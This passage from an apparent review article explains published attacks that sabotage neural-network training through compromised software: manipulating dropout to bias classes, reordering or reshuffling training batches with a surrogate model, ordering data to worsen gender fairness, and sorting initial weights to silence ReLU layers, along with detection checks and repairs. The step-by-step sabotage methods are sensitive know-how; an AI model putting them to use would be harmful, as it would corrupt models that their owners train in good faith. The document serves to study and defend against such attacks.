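Near the end of the network, those groups largely match the classes. The attack finds them by running Ward clustering on each batch. This method starts with every image in its own group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose union adds the least spread. When a group of at least ten images appears, the attack lets the group's first ten images through to the separated neurons in that same batch.

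The attack can't collect images of one class gradually over many batches, because the groups are unlabeled and the attacker can't tell whether groups from two batches both consist of airplanes. For the same reason, the attacker can't choose which class to target. Telling whether a group consists of airplanes or frogs would require solving the classification problem that the network is still learning to solve.

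Yuan and colleagues ran this attack 12 times on CIFAR-10, once for each epoch. These are six of the runs.

| Epoch | Images in the group | Overall accuracy (normally 82.8%) | Recall of the most common class, normal → attacked | Its precision, normal → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 frogs, 3 deer, 3 others | 81.5% | 88.8% → 90.6% | 84.0% → 79.6% |
| 4 | 6 airplanes, 4 ships | 78.7% | 84.5% → 94.9% | 84.6% → 58.0% |
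| 6 | All ships | 77.7% | 89.3% → 97.7% | 88.3% → 58.2% |
| 8 | 8 frogs, 2 cats | 75.2% | 88.8% → 97.9% | 84.0% → 45.2% |
| 9 | Mostly deer, some horses | 78.6% | 68.1% → 54.7% | 68.5% → 70.9% |
| 10 | All trucks | 73.4% | 89.5% → 99.1% | 88.4% → 41.8% |

In 11 of the 12 runs, the model leaned towards the most common class in the group. The exception came in the ninth epoch, when the group was mostly deer but the model leaned towards horses. This pattern is evidence that the damage from this kind of attack does not come only from leaving a tenth of the layer untrained, since untrained neurons alone would not make the model lean so reliably towards whichever class had been let through. The paper reports no run in which the separated neurons received nothing, which would have tested this directly.

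Accuracy often fell further in the blind runs. Losses ranged from 1.3 to 9.4 points and averaged 4.2, compared with 1.5 for the attack with labels. The comparison favours the attack with labels, because its figure is the best of five runs, while each blind figure comes from a single run. But an attacker who only controls a software package can't discard bad runs, so the blind figures are probably closer to what that attacker would get. The largest drop, from 82.8% to 73.4%, might well make an owner reject the model.

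Several of the most damaging runs were late, which conflicts with the earlier finding that late exposure has less effect. The groups were purer by then, but in the ten-airplane test they were pure in every epoch. The different classes and the variation between single runs might explain the conflict. It's still unclear whether an attacker gains anything by acting early.

The blind attack also needs enough images of one class in a batch. A CIFAR-10 batch contains about 13 images of each class, but a CIFAR-100 batch contains only one or two, and the chance that ten apple images land in the same batch is less than one in a million. An attacker would have to use bigger batches, fewer images or a group of mixed classes. Yuan and colleagues tested the blind version only on CIFAR-10.

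They suggest two ways to aim the attack at a particular class. An attacker who knows the label of a single training image could wait for the group that contains it, or could use another model, even a less accurate one, to label the images in each group and take the majority label. The second method would probably require the images themselves, which a dropout layer doesn't receive.

### Are larger models more exposed?

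Yuan and colleagues base their claim about larger models partly on neuron separation, which lowered precision by 2.3 points on MNIST, 19.5 on CIFAR-10 and 34.6 on CIFAR-100, with a larger network each time. One possible reason they give is that more varied data contain less repetition, so it matters more which examples the attacker shows or hides. Another is that a larger network has more ways to do well overall while failing on one class.

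Both are plausible, but the experiment can't establish either because the dataset and the network again changed together. The attack changed too, since target images on CIFAR-100 were five times as likely to get through dropout.

Precision also depends on how common the class is. Suppose a model recognises 98% of the target images and wrongly gives the target's label to 1.1% of the others. If the target makes up 1% of the images, as apples do in CIFAR-100, precision is 47%. If it makes up 10%, as airplanes do in CIFAR-10, precision is 91%, even though the error rates are the same. Some of the extra loss of precision on CIFAR-100 therefore comes from having 100 classes rather than from the size of the network.

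The results are mixed when measured by the number of affected images. The attack made the CIFAR-10 model mislabel an additional 3.9% of non-airplane images as airplanes, while the CIFAR-100 model mislabelled only an additional 0.9% of non-apple images as apples. Relative to the normal number of errors, however, false apples rose sixfold and false airplanes about threefold. The experiments used one network on each of three small image datasets, which is a weak basis for predictions about models thousands of times larger. Settling the matter would require training networks of several sizes on one dataset with identical attack settings.

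### Where the attack could still work

An attacker who wants to separate 10% of a layer's neurons needs a dropout rate of at least 10%, because those neurons are set to zero almost all the time. At exactly 10%, the separated neurons would account for nearly all the dropout, and the other neurons would get almost none. At a rate of 5%, the attacker could separate only 5% of the neurons, which had little effect on CIFAR-10. Letting more examples through the separated neurons might compensate, but nobody seems to have tested this.

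Developers could return to using dropout when pretraining large language models if they run short of fresh text and train on the same data many times. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model repeatedly on the same 75 million tokens (words or pieces of words). It did best on unseen text after 16 epochs, then got steadily worse as it overfitted.

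But developers can also reduce this overfitting without dropout. The method that Chen and colleagues studied, which replaces some of the input tokens with random ones, among other changes, delayed it. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a large improvement from strong weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Weight decay involves no random choice, so this kind of attacker has nothing to manipulate. An attacker might manipulate the random choices in token replacement to obscure chosen words without changing the stored text, but that attack would differ from the one on dropout and is so far hypothetical.

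Some research models still pretrain with dropout. *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts* (2025) describes one that blanks whole tokens at a default rate of 0.15 and applies dropout at a rate of 0.2 inside its attention layers, which combine information from different words.

Dropout is more common in fine-tuning. Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices called adapters. *An empirical study of LoRA-based fine-tuning of large language models* (2026) recommends dropout on the adapters, especially when training data are limited. *Leaner Training, Lower Leakage* (2025) favours a moderate dropout rate because it also helps keep the model from memorising its training text.

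The dropout rates are mostly low. *Are Large Brainwave Foundation Models Capable Yet?* (2025) cites earlier advice to use 0.1 for language models with 7 or 13 billion weights and 0.05 for models with 33 or 65 billion. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) tests no rate above 0.05. In *FedLoDrop* (2025), which applies dropout to LoRA in federated learning, average results began to decline at 0.3. If larger models get lower rates, as the earlier advice suggests, the attacker can drop less in the models that Yuan and colleagues expect to be more vulnerable.

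The brainwave study is an exception, as it chose a rate of 0.5 for a model with only 5.8 million weights that classifies brain recordings. *asLLR* (2025) also recommends 0.5, for a language model that ranks sales leads, although its results were good at both ends of the range it tested and worse in the middle.

A high dropout rate isn't sufficient. Yuan and colleagues attacked the layer directly before the output, where every neuron has its own weight to "airplane". Adapters usually sit deeper in the network, where neurons have no such weight, and the frozen part of the model still carries the full activations past them. An attacker could probably hide an example from an adapter, but it's uncertain whether neuron separation would produce the same bias there. The most likely target today is a fine-tuned classifier with dropout just before its output and a rate of 0.1 or more. The rate of 0.15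 that Liu and colleagues used to fine-tune their sentence classifiers would let an attacker separate a tenth of the neurons.

The dropout attacks do not seem to have been independently replicated yet. Prabhu and colleagues list dropout among the random choices an attacker could exploit, but cite the original results for it.

*Covert Attacks on Machine Learning Training in Passively Secure MPC* (2025) describes the most similar attack, which does not use dropout. It targets secure multi-party computation, in which several parties train a model together without revealing their data to one another. A dishonest party can add errors that force all the ReLU outputs for an example to zero. This removes all of that example's gradient except the part for the final layer's biases, much as sample dropping does when it blanks a row. The attacker can do this without seeing the data or the current weights,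 and no dropout rate limits how many examples it can remove.

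## Changing the order in which training data arrive

The dropout attacks interfere with the network's arithmetic. An attacker who controls data loading can instead change only the order in which examples reach the network. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2021) showed in *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* that this can leave an image classifier no more accurate than random guessing, even though every image is genuine and correctly labeled.

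Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) trains a model on one randomly drawn batch at a time. Because the draws are random, the batch gradients on average equal the gradient of the whole dataset. Developers rarely check that the draws are random. The attack code could sit in the operating system, the disk, the storage manager, the sampling software or the code that fetches batches ahead of time. In a large project, different people may control each of these.

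### Why the order matters

Suppose a model has one weight, w, and two training examples. Example A has the loss ½(w − 1)², which is lowest at w = 1, and example B has the loss ½(w + 1)², which is lowest at w = −1. Both losses have a curvature of 1, meaning that the gradient rises by 1 when w rises by 1. The average of the two losses is lowest at w = 0. Training starts there, with a learning rate of 0.1.

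| Order | w after the first step | w after the second step |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 0 − 0.1 × (0 − 1) = 0.1 | 0.1 − 0.1 × (0.1 + 1) = −0.01 |
| B, then A | 0 − 0.1 × (0 + 1) = −0.1 | −0.1 − 0.1 × (−0.1 − 1) = +0.01 |

At the starting point, the two gradients are −1 and +1, so they would cancel if the program computed both there. But it computes the second gradient after the first step has moved the weight, and by then that gradient is slightly larger in magnitude.

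For a whole epoch of plain gradient descent, the result is

w_end = w − η Σ_j g_j + η² Σ_j Σ_{k<j} H_j g_k + higher-order terms,

where g_j is the gradient of batch j and H_j is its curvature, both measured at the starting weights. The first sum is the same in any order. The second pairs each batch with every batch that came before it, so it depends on the order. With A first, it comes to 0.1² × 1 × (−1) = −0.01, which is exactly where the weight ended up.

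One hundredth is very little, but the effect builds up when the data are sorted. The weight ends at about −0.05 if ten copies of A alternate with ten of B, starting with A, but at −0.42 if all the copies of A come first.

Shumailov and colleagues also prove, for a model with a single weight, when sorting the batches from the largest gradient to the smallest is guaranteed to increase the expected size of the order-dependent term. If there are many batches, their gradients follow a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the curvature lies between m and M, it is enough that

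σ/μ ≥ √π × (M/m − 1).

If the largest curvature is 1.5 times the smallest, for example, the standard deviation has to be at least 0.89 times the mean. Gradients averaged over a random batch of 32 are about 5.7 times less spread out than those of single examples, so an attacker who can't change what is in each batch has much less variation to exploit.

The equation shows that order matters, but it can't predict how much accuracy a real model will lose. An epoch on CIFAR-10 with batches of 32 has about 1,560 steps, and the main CIFAR-10 experiments used a learning rate of 0.1. With so many large steps, the higher-order terms may not be small. Those experiments also used Adam, which the equation doesn't describe.

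The effect doesn't require a neural network. Shumailov and colleagues fitted a straight line to noisy points, updating on one point at a time in order of error, and the line's two parameters kept oscillating around the right values. When they used batches of four and reordered only whole batches, the parameters converged.

### Reordering batches or reshuffling examples

An attacker can reorder whole batches, leaving the randomly drawn contents of each batch unchanged, or move examples between batches while still using each example once per epoch. Changing the order within a single batch has no effect, because the program averages the gradients over the batch.

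Suppose eight examples have losses of 1 to 8, and a random draw puts them in the batches (3, 8), (1, 6), (2, 7) and (4, 5). An attacker who reorders these batches doesn't change their average losses, which range from 3.5 to 5.5. By reshuffling the examples between batches, the attacker can form (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6) and (7, 8), whose averages range from 1.5 to 7.5. The first and last of these batches are much less representative of the dataset, which has an average loss of 4.5.

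The attack uses four orderings, which look like this when the attacker reshuffles the eight examples:

| Ordering | Batches in order of arrival |
|---|---|
| Low to high | (1, 2), (3, 4), (5, 6), (7, 8) |
| High to low | (7, 8), (5, 6), (3, 4), (1, 2) |
| Oscillating inward | (7, 8), (1, 2), (5, 6), (3, 4) |
| Oscillating outward | (5, 6), (3, 4), (7, 8), (1, 2) |

### How the attacker ranks the examples

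To sort examples by loss, the attacker needs a model to compute the losses. If the attacker cannot access the victim's model, they train a surrogate, a separate and usually smaller model, on the same batches.

1. During the first epoch, the attacker passes the data on in their normal order, records every example and trains the surrogate.
2. At the start of each later epoch, the attacker uses the surrogate to compute a loss for every recorded example or batch, and sorts them.
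3. When the training program requests a batch, the attacker discards the one it would have received and delivers the next one from the sorted list. The surrogate trains on that batch too.

Sorting by gradient would be closer to the theory but would take more computation. The loss is a reasonable substitute because an example the model already classifies confidently has both a small loss and a small gradient. In the NeurIPS version of the paper, Shumailov and colleagues acknowledge that this link may not hold for every model.

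The surrogate can be crude. When LeNet-5, a small network from the 1990s, was the surrogate for ResNet-18, a much stronger one, reshuffling did as much damage as it did with ResNet-18's own losses.

Shumailov and colleagues describe an attacker with no access to the model and no prior knowledge of the data, but the attacker must still read every example and its label, store them all or be able to fetch them, and train a second network without anyone noticing the extra computing. This is more plausible in a compromised data-loading library than inside a disk. An attacker in the disk would also have to return the right label with each swapped image, or the attack would turn into mislabelling.

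The attack also begins only in the second epoch, so the published version can't work on a model that goes through its data only once, as many large language models do in pretraining. An attacker might hold back part of the data stream and sort that, but the paper doesn't test this.

A commenter on the blog post *Manipulating a machine-learning method by feeding it doctored training data* (2023) objects that anyone who can change the order of the training data could presumably change the data as well. The reply gives the counterexample of a contributor who can't write to the dataset but can influence the order by proposing a harmless-looking code change that fixes the random seed "to make training more reproducible". But choosing a seed only lets an attacker pick among random-looking orders, which gives much less control than sorting the data.

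### What happened to accuracy

Shumailov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs and ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100 for 200. They also trained a small text classifier for 50 epochs on AG News, a collection of news articles on four topics. The ranges below cover the four orderings, with batches of 32.

| Dataset | Normal test accuracy | Batches reordered | Examples reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
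| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 78.2–79.7% | 26.1–31.0% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 51.5–54.0% | 18.0–31.4% |
| AG News | 90.9% | 90.4–91.8% | 56.5–89.2% |

Each figure comes from the model with the lowest test loss in its run. In the reshuffling runs on images, that was the model after the first epoch, when the attacker was still recording data and had not changed anything. The 26% accuracy on CIFAR-10 is therefore the result of one epoch of undisturbed training. In almost all later epochs, the models did little better than the 10% expected from guessing. An owner who saved the model after each epoch could recover the 26% version, but one who kept only the last version would probably have a useless model.

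The training accuracies reported for the same CIFAR-100 runs don't fit this account. They are between 96% and 99.9%, far higher than a network could plausibly reach in one epoch, so they were probably measured later in the runs.

On CIFAR-10, reordering the training data raised training accuracy from 95.5% to more than 99% but lowered test accuracy by about 11 or 12 points, which suggests that the network was memorising its training images. An owner who watched only the training log would think the run was going unusually well, but a test on held-out images would reveal the drop in accuracy.

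The text classifier, trained on AG News, was harder to damage. Reordering had no clear effect on it. Three of the four reshuffling orders lowered its accuracy by 25 to 34 points, but the fourth, oscillating inward, lowered it by only 1.6. These figures come from single runs, and the paper reports a standard deviation between runs of 1 to 3 points for images and up to 15 for text, so small differences on AG News cannot be distinguished from noise.

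Shumailov and colleagues call attacks that lower accuracy "integrity" attacks and those that slow training "availability" attacks. Both are availability attacks in the sense used for the dropout attacks, because they affect the whole model. The paper doesn't report precision or recall for individual classes.

### Fresh batches make reordering almost harmless

In the runs above, the attacker recorded the data in the first epoch and replayed them in all the later ones, which changes more than the order. When the attacker only reorders batches, each batch contains the same images for the whole run. Replaying also repeats the random crops and rotations from the first epoch, so the network keeps seeing identical pixels, which are easier to memorise.

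Shumailov and colleagues repeated the attacks with data that the program sampled afresh every epoch. These are the results, again with batches of 32.

| Dataset | Normal test accuracy | Fresh batches, reordered | Fresh data, reshuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 90.5% | 89.4–90.3% | 10.6–35.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 75.6% | 72.4–74.9% | 56.6–62.4% |
| AG News | 90.9% | 90.1–91.0% | 49.7–88.5% |

Reordering now lowers accuracy by at most about 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 3 on CIFAR-100, which is hard to distinguish from normal variation between runs. Most of the 12-point drop in the earlier experiment therefore probably came from replaying the same batches and crops rather than from their order. A run that replayed the recorded batches in random order would test this, but the results don't include one.

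An attacker who controls only the disk can't freeze the crops and rotations, because training programs usually apply them after reading the images.

Reshuffling remains harmful because the attacker can fill each batch with unrepresentative examples. On CIFAR-10, the model's best accuracy was at chance level under two of the four orderings. The damage was smaller on CIFAR-100 with batches of 32, where accuracy fell by 13 to 19 points, but with batches of 128 the model reached only 13% to 17%.

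### Attacking a single epoch

An attacker may have access to a training run for only a short time. To test the effect of a brief attack, Shumailov and colleagues changed the order of the data in only the tenth epoch of a ResNet-18 run and left it random in the rest. The worst ordering filled each batch with examples of a single class. Some orderings wiped out much of what the network had learned, and it took many epochs to recover. Ninety epochs after the attack, a model that had received whole batches in order of rising loss was still 3 points less accurate than normal.

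That last figure is weaker evidence than it looks. A gap of 3 points is about as large as the variation between runs, and reordering fresh batches in every epoch lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models by less than that. The run also stopped at epoch 100, so we don't know whether the gap would have closed. But even a temporary setback costs money if the owner pays for computing by the hour.

### When replacing examples stops being a change of order

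In the third variant, replacement, the attacker can repeat some examples and leave others out. This is still a training-process attack because the stored files and labels don't change, but the model no longer learns from the dataset its owner chose. An attacker who withheld every airplane example would hide that class as completely as sample dropping does, and no dropout rate would limit how many examples the attacker could withhold.

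Replacement arguably changes the data the model trains on, even though it leaves the stored data intact. An owner who counted how often each example reached the model would notice replacement but not reordering or reshuffling, because those two still use every example exactly once per epoch.

Shumailov and colleagues also used replacement to plant a backdoor. They chose genuine images whose combined gradient resembled that of images with a trigger. In their best setting, the model classified 91% of triggered images as the attacker intended.

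### Turning the order against one group

The order of training data can also harm one group of people while overall accuracy stays almost the same. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) investigates why models trained in the same way on the same data often differ a lot in how evenly they treat men and women.

The researchers trained small neural networks on US survey data to predict whether a person earns at least $50,000 a year. They compared men and women on the share of high earners the model classified correctly and the share of low earners it misclassified as high earners. They measured unfairness as the average of the two gaps.

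The order of the data was the main cause of the differences. When 50 runs shared a sequence of shuffles but started from different weights, their fairness scores rose and fell together, with an average correlation of 0.94. When the runs shared the starting weights but used different shuffles, the correlation was 0.04.

The most recent batches influence a model most. Ganesh and colleagues took 1,000 saved models with different training histories and trained them all further on the same batches, and their fairness scores converged. High-earning women were the smallest group in the data, and the models were least certain about them, so a small update changed more of the predictions about them.

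An attacker can exploit this without a surrogate model. In the adversarial version, the last batches of a single epoch contain three low-earning women for every high-earning woman, and the remaining examples come first, so the epoch still contains every example once. Training already trained models for one such epoch made them clearly less fair, while their overall score stayed about the same.

Reweighing, a standard method for reducing bias that gives more weight to underrepresented combinations of group and label, didn't stop the attack. Another standard method, a loss function that penalises unequal error rates, limited the damage because it keeps adjusting to the model's current errors, but unfairness still rose.

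This is the closest published case to a class-targeted ordering attack. The attacker must know each person's sex and income label and control the end of training. The findings also suggest that one more epoch in a balanced order should undo most of the bias. When the last batches contained equal numbers of high- and low-earning women, the ordinary models became about as fair as models trained with the usual bias-reduction methods.

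A popular illustration of ordering attacks comes from *Manipulating Machine-Learning Systems through the Order of the Training Data*, which describes a lender that wants a secretly sexist credit-scoring model. The lender collects representative data but starts training on ten rich men and ten poor women. If the last batches matter most, twenty examples at the start of a long run would probably have little effect, and the lender would do better to save them for the end.

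### Attempts with less control, and a wider claim about order

An attacker may be able to control the order of only a few examples. In *Let the Neurons Die*, Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026) arranged 100 of the 60,000 MNIST training images and placed them before the rest. They tried to exploit the fact that a ReLU neuron whose weighted sum is negative for every input receives no gradient and may never recover. They therefore picked, one at a time, the image that would most reduce the sum of the weights in a chosen layer.

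After five epochs, accuracy was 95.04%, compared with 95.93% for normal training. This small difference is uncertain because Li and colleagues ran each condition only once, with one fixed seed. Arranging 50 images did less damage than arranging 20, which suggests that chance affected the results.

The attack also takes a lot of computation. At each position, the attacker tries every unused image from a pool of 5,000, replaying all the earlier choices before each trial. If the attacker follows the published procedure literally, placing 100 images takes about 25 million updates, while the victim processes only 300,000 images in five epochs. Unlike the surrogate attack, it requires full access to the model. Li and colleagues did far more damage by adding synthetic images, but adding images is data poisoning rather than reordering.

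LeDoux (2026), in *The Order Is The Message*, measured that the order of the examples accounts for about 85% of the gradient's total size in each epoch, even with random shuffling. Under random shuffling these contributions point in different directions and largely cancel, while a consistent order lets them add up.

His main experiment trained models on arithmetic with remainders, using 0.3% of all possible sums. Two fixed orders led to a test accuracy of 99.5%, while a third, designed to prevent learning, did so entirely. But a model trained on randomly shuffled data reached only 0.30% after 5,000 epochs, so the third order could hardly have done worse than random shuffling. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the order of the data can help learning than that it can harm it.

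As LeDoux warns, inspecting the examples can't reveal this kind of influence. A record of their order would reveal it but wouldn't by itself prove sabotage, because developers sometimes sort examples from easy to hard. LeDoux cites earlier work in which a carefully chosen order made training converge faster than random shuffling.

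## Rearranging the initial weights

An attacker who tampers with a model's starting weights finishes before training begins and, unlike one who reorders the training data, doesn't have to stay active while the model trains. Grosse, Trost and colleagues (2019) showed in *Adversarial Initialization* that rearranging a network's random starting weights can be enough to halve its final accuracy.

The attacker gets a doctored copy of a deep-learning library onto the victim's computer by breaking in or by publishing the copy online. The doctored code has access to the shape of each weight matrix but not to the data or labels. The victim monitors the loss and the mean and variance of the weights, and will look for a fault if the network learns nothing at all. The attacker therefore leaves the mean and variance unchanged and tries to make the network mediocre or slow to train.

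Cruder sabotage would be easier to spot than rearranging the weights. Shrinking all the weights, for example, changes their variance. Grosse and colleagues found that cutting the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.000001 slowed training and lowered accuracy, but developers choose the learning rate themselves and often experiment with it. Grosse and colleagues dismissed attacks on dropout for a similar reason, but they considered only changes to the dropout rate. Yuan and colleagues' later attacks leave the rate alone and choose which neurons to drop.

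### How two layers cancel the signal

The attack exploits ReLU, the function max(0, z). Two successive layers with ReLU compute

y = ReLU(B × ReLU(A × x + a) + b),

where x is the input, A and B are the weight matrices, and a and b are the biases. Each row of a matrix holds the weights going into one neuron.

The attacker lets the library draw both matrices at random, then sorts them. In A, the attacker puts the smaller half of the values in the top rows and the larger half in the bottom rows. Developers commonly scale inputs to between 0 and 1, so the top neurons get negative sums and output zero, while the bottom neurons output large positive numbers. In B, the attacker puts the larger values in the columns that multiply the top neurons' outputs, where they have no effect because those outputs are zero. The smaller values, nearly all negative, go in the columns that multiply the bottom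 neurons' outputs. Every sum in the second layer is then negative, so every output is zero.

In this small example, the biases are zero and the input is (1, 0.5). Each matrix contains the same eight weights, which add up to zero.

| Neuron | Incoming weights | Weighted sum | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, neuron 1 | −0.7, −0.1 | −0.75 | 0 |
| Layer 1, neuron 2 | −0.3, −0.5 | −0.55 | 0 |
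| Layer 1, neuron 3 | 0.1, 0.6 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Layer 1, neuron 4 | 0.4, 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| Layer 2, neuron 1 | 0.6, 0.1, −0.7, −0.3 | −0.475 | 0 |
| Layer 2, neuron 2 | 0.4, 0.5, −0.1, −0.5 | −0.365 | 0 |

Any other input without negative values gives the same two zeros at the end. Training can't repair this, because a ReLU neuron with a negative sum passes no gradient back. The weights in A and B never change, and the layers after them receive only zeros. Training can still adjust the biases in those later layers, but the network gives the same answer to every input.

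Some permutations are harmless. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) explains that swapping two neurons, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, does not change what the network computes. Grosse and colleagues' attack instead moves individual weights from one neuron to another.

### One neuron with 100 inputs

A larger neuron shows how reliable the effect is. Suppose it has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1 with equal chance, a bias of zero, and weights from the lower half of a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. The mean of that half is −σ × √(2/π), or about −0.8σ. On average 50 of the inputs are 1, so the average sum is 50 × (−0.8σ) = −40σ. Across different sets of inputs, the sum varies with a standard deviation of about 5σ. To become active, the neuron would need a sum eight standard deviations above its average. The chance of this is even lower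 than that figure suggests, because almost none of the weights are positive.

Chance alone would practically never silence a whole layer. *Probabilistic bounds on neuron death in deep rectifier networks* (Rister and Rubin, 2020) showed that if the weights are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, all n neurons of a layer are silent for a given input with probability 2^−n. For a layer of 49 neurons, that is about one in 560 trillion.

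The sorted matrices could in principle occur by chance, as Grosse and colleagues point out, but even in a 10 × 10 matrix, the 50 smallest weights would all land in the top five rows only about once in 10^29 draws.

The calculation depends on the inputs having no negative values. Many developers subtract the average from each pixel, which makes about half the values negative. The sorted first layer would then still respond to many images. The attacker could probably avoid this by sorting a later pair of layers, which receive the non-negative outputs of earlier ReLUs.

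### Leaving the network some capacity

A network that learns nothing would alert its owner, so Grosse and colleagues designed two milder versions. The soft knockout attack uses a setting r to move the boundary between small and large values, so that some neurons may stay active. The shift attack controls the number of active neurons more directly. In a fully connected network, its shift setting equals that number. According to Grosse's thesis, she first found a way to silence neurons by optimisation, Trost extended this to soft knockout, and Marius Mosbach suggested the shift.

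They tested the attacks on MNIST's handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST's clothing images, and CIFAR-10. For the two MNIST sets, they trained fully connected networks with hidden layers of 392 and 49 neurons for 300 epochs. For CIFAR-10, they trained LeNet, a small convolutional network also used as a surrogate in the ordering attacks, for 200 epochs. They trained 50 networks in each condition, each from a different seed, and recorded the best test accuracy and the epoch in which it occurred.

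| Dataset and network | Normal accuracy | Best accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | above 98% | about 50% |
| Fashion-MNIST, fully connected | above 90% | about 50% |

The Fashion-MNIST result became the headline figure of the conference version, *On the Security Relevance of Initial Weights in Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

Soft knockout gave the attacker little control over the fully connected networks. On Fashion-MNIST, every network failed completely when r was above 0.3. At 0.25, some failed and others learned. At 0.2, most reached normal accuracy but took longer. A network with any real chance of updating its weights seems able to recover.

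The shift attack was easier to adjust. With four or eight active neurons, the fully connected networks lost a lot of accuracy without failing entirely, although several of the MNIST networks did no better than guessing. On Fashion-MNIST, training also took about 50 epochs longer. But 10 active neurons were enough for normal accuracy on MNIST, and 12 were enough on Fashion-MNIST. The range that works for the attacker is therefore narrow, and the attacker has to guess where it lies because it depends on how hard the task is.

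Grosse and colleagues suggest that the size of the victim's network hints at how hard her task is, since people build larger networks for harder tasks. If the victim responds to poor results by enlarging the network, she may eventually succeed, but with a bigger model than she needed.

LeNet behaved differently. Most networks failed with a shift of four. With a shift of eight, average accuracy fell sharply, to about 43% when the attack affected one filter and about 50% when it affected 16. Most of these networks peaked early and then got worse, so the attack generally shortened the time to the best result.

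Very small networks mostly resist the sorting attacks because a sum over a few inputs is less predictable. Soft knockout slowed the training of networks that judged credit applications from 14 features or detected spam from 56, but had little effect on their final accuracy. For these networks, Grosse and colleagues used the older optimisation method, which takes less than a second to search for weights that minimise the network's outputs on random data while keeping the overall size of each weight matrix constant. The attacked networks either failed completely or reached normal accuracy more slowly, so this version is hard to tune too.

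These are all availability attacks. Grosse and colleagues didn't measure precision or recall. A network with four active neurons may well confuse some classes more than others, but an attacker who knows nothing about the data can't choose which ones.

### Would the owner notice?

Rearranging the entries of a matrix does not change its mean, variance or histogram. The standard tests that Prabhu and colleagues describe for checking random draws (the Z test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test and the chi-squared test) give the same result for a sorted matrix as for an untouched one, because they compare the values with the expected distribution and ignore their positions. Inspecting the random number generator wouldn't reveal the attack either, because the attacker rearranges the weights after they have been drawn correctly.

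But the means of individual rows do change. In an untampered matrix with 100 inputs per neuron, row means have a standard deviation of about 0.1σ around zero. In the sorted matrix A, they are about −0.8σ or +0.8σ, eight standard deviations from zero, which a few lines of code would detect.

In B, the pattern is in the columns. Each row contains both small and large values, so its mean is close to zero and checking only the rows would miss the tampering. With 49 neurons in the second layer, the mean of an untampered column has a standard deviation of about 0.14σ. The means of the sorted columns are more than five times that far from zero.

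This check follows from the attack's design. Grosse and colleagues don't test it, but they say that anyone who plots the full weight matrices, or the filters of a convolutional network, will see the pattern.

Sorting less strictly would make the row means less extreme, but the neurons would activate more often. In the 100-input example, the row mean is eight standard deviations too low, and the neuron's average sum is also eight standard deviations below zero. These two numbers are nearly equal for any neuron with inputs of this kind, so a neuron that stays silent for 999 inputs in 1,000 has a row mean about three standard deviations too low. One such row could occur by chance, but not half a layer of them. An attacker who knew something about the data might find a better disguise, such as placing negative weights only on pixels that are usually bright.

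The best time to run the check is before training, since ordinary training also shifts row means. Some evidence should survive training, because the weights into a permanently silent neuron receive no gradient. They keep exactly the attacker's values unless weight decay shrinks them.

An owner who suspects tampering can easily repair the weights by shuffling the entries of each matrix, which turns it back into an ordinary random draw. She could also do this as a routine precaution, as long as the shuffling code doesn't come from the same tampered library.

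It is unclear whether the victim would become suspicious. The loss still falls during training, as it would in an unsabotaged network that is too small for its task. Grosse and colleagues looked at 115 relevant questions about failing neural networks on the question-and-answer sites Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange. Most answers attributed the problem to a bug (32.2%) or the data (31.3%), or suggested changing the model (30.4%). Only four answers could have led someone to discover the attack, and three of those concerned networks that were plainly not learning or whose loss was growing out of control. The fourth advised checking the gradients on a small batch. The people asking were not victims of sabotage, and the study is better evidence of habits in 2019 than of what a careful company would do now.

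The size of the accuracy drop is a bigger problem for the attacker. A fall from 98% to 50% on MNIST is hard to miss because the expected accuracy is well known. On a new dataset, the owner has no published results to compare with, but she can train a linear classifier as a baseline. It has no hidden ReLU layers for the attacker to silence, and it scores well above 50% on MNIST. If a deep network does much worse than a linear classifier on the same data, something is probably wrong with the network or its training.

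She could also train again from another seed. This is sensible even without an attack, since some of the untampered networks in the MNIST and Fashion-MNIST experiments reached only 60% or 80% accuracy. A new seed usually fixes a run that failed by bad luck, but it doesn't stop the attack, because the library sorts every new set of weights too. Repeating the run with a clean copy of the library would help her tell whether the cause was the attack or bad luck.

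### Normalisation, shortcuts and other activations

The networks in these experiments were simple even for 2019. Grosse and colleagues report that changing the initialiser, optimiser, learning rate or activation function doesn't prevent the attack, but two common components of deeper networks probably weaken it considerably.

Batch normalisation subtracts each neuron's average over the current batch and rescales the result, usually just before the ReLU. The neuron with 100 inputs has an average sum of −40σ before normalisation. Afterwards, its average is zero and it is active for about half the examples. Rister and Rubin show that centring the sums practically guarantees that at least one example gets through each layer. In their simulations, batch normalisation kept networks from dying completely, although it didn't raise the share of examples that got through. They studied ordinary random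 weights, so its effect on sorted weights is inferred.

Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. Rister and Rubin explain that this gives the signal a path around a dead layer, though it doesn't keep neurons alive. An attacker could still waste the capacity of each layer sorted this way, but the rest of the network would keep learning. ResNet-18, which the ordering attacks reduced to guessing, has both components, so it would probably be a much harder target for this attack.

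A different activation function may help less. Leaky ReLU lets a small fraction of a negative sum through, and swish is a smooth curve of roughly the same shape. Rister and Rubin suspect that the resulting gradients are too small to make much practical difference once averaged over a batch.

Rister and Rubin also propose a repair for unlucky starting weights. The program runs the dataset through the network once, layer by layer. If a layer silences more than half of the examples that reached it, the program reverses the sign of all the layer's weights and biases, which makes those examples active again. This should revive the second layer after a full knockout. The repair probably wouldn't detect the shift attack, because an example counts as active if even one neuron in the layer responds to it.

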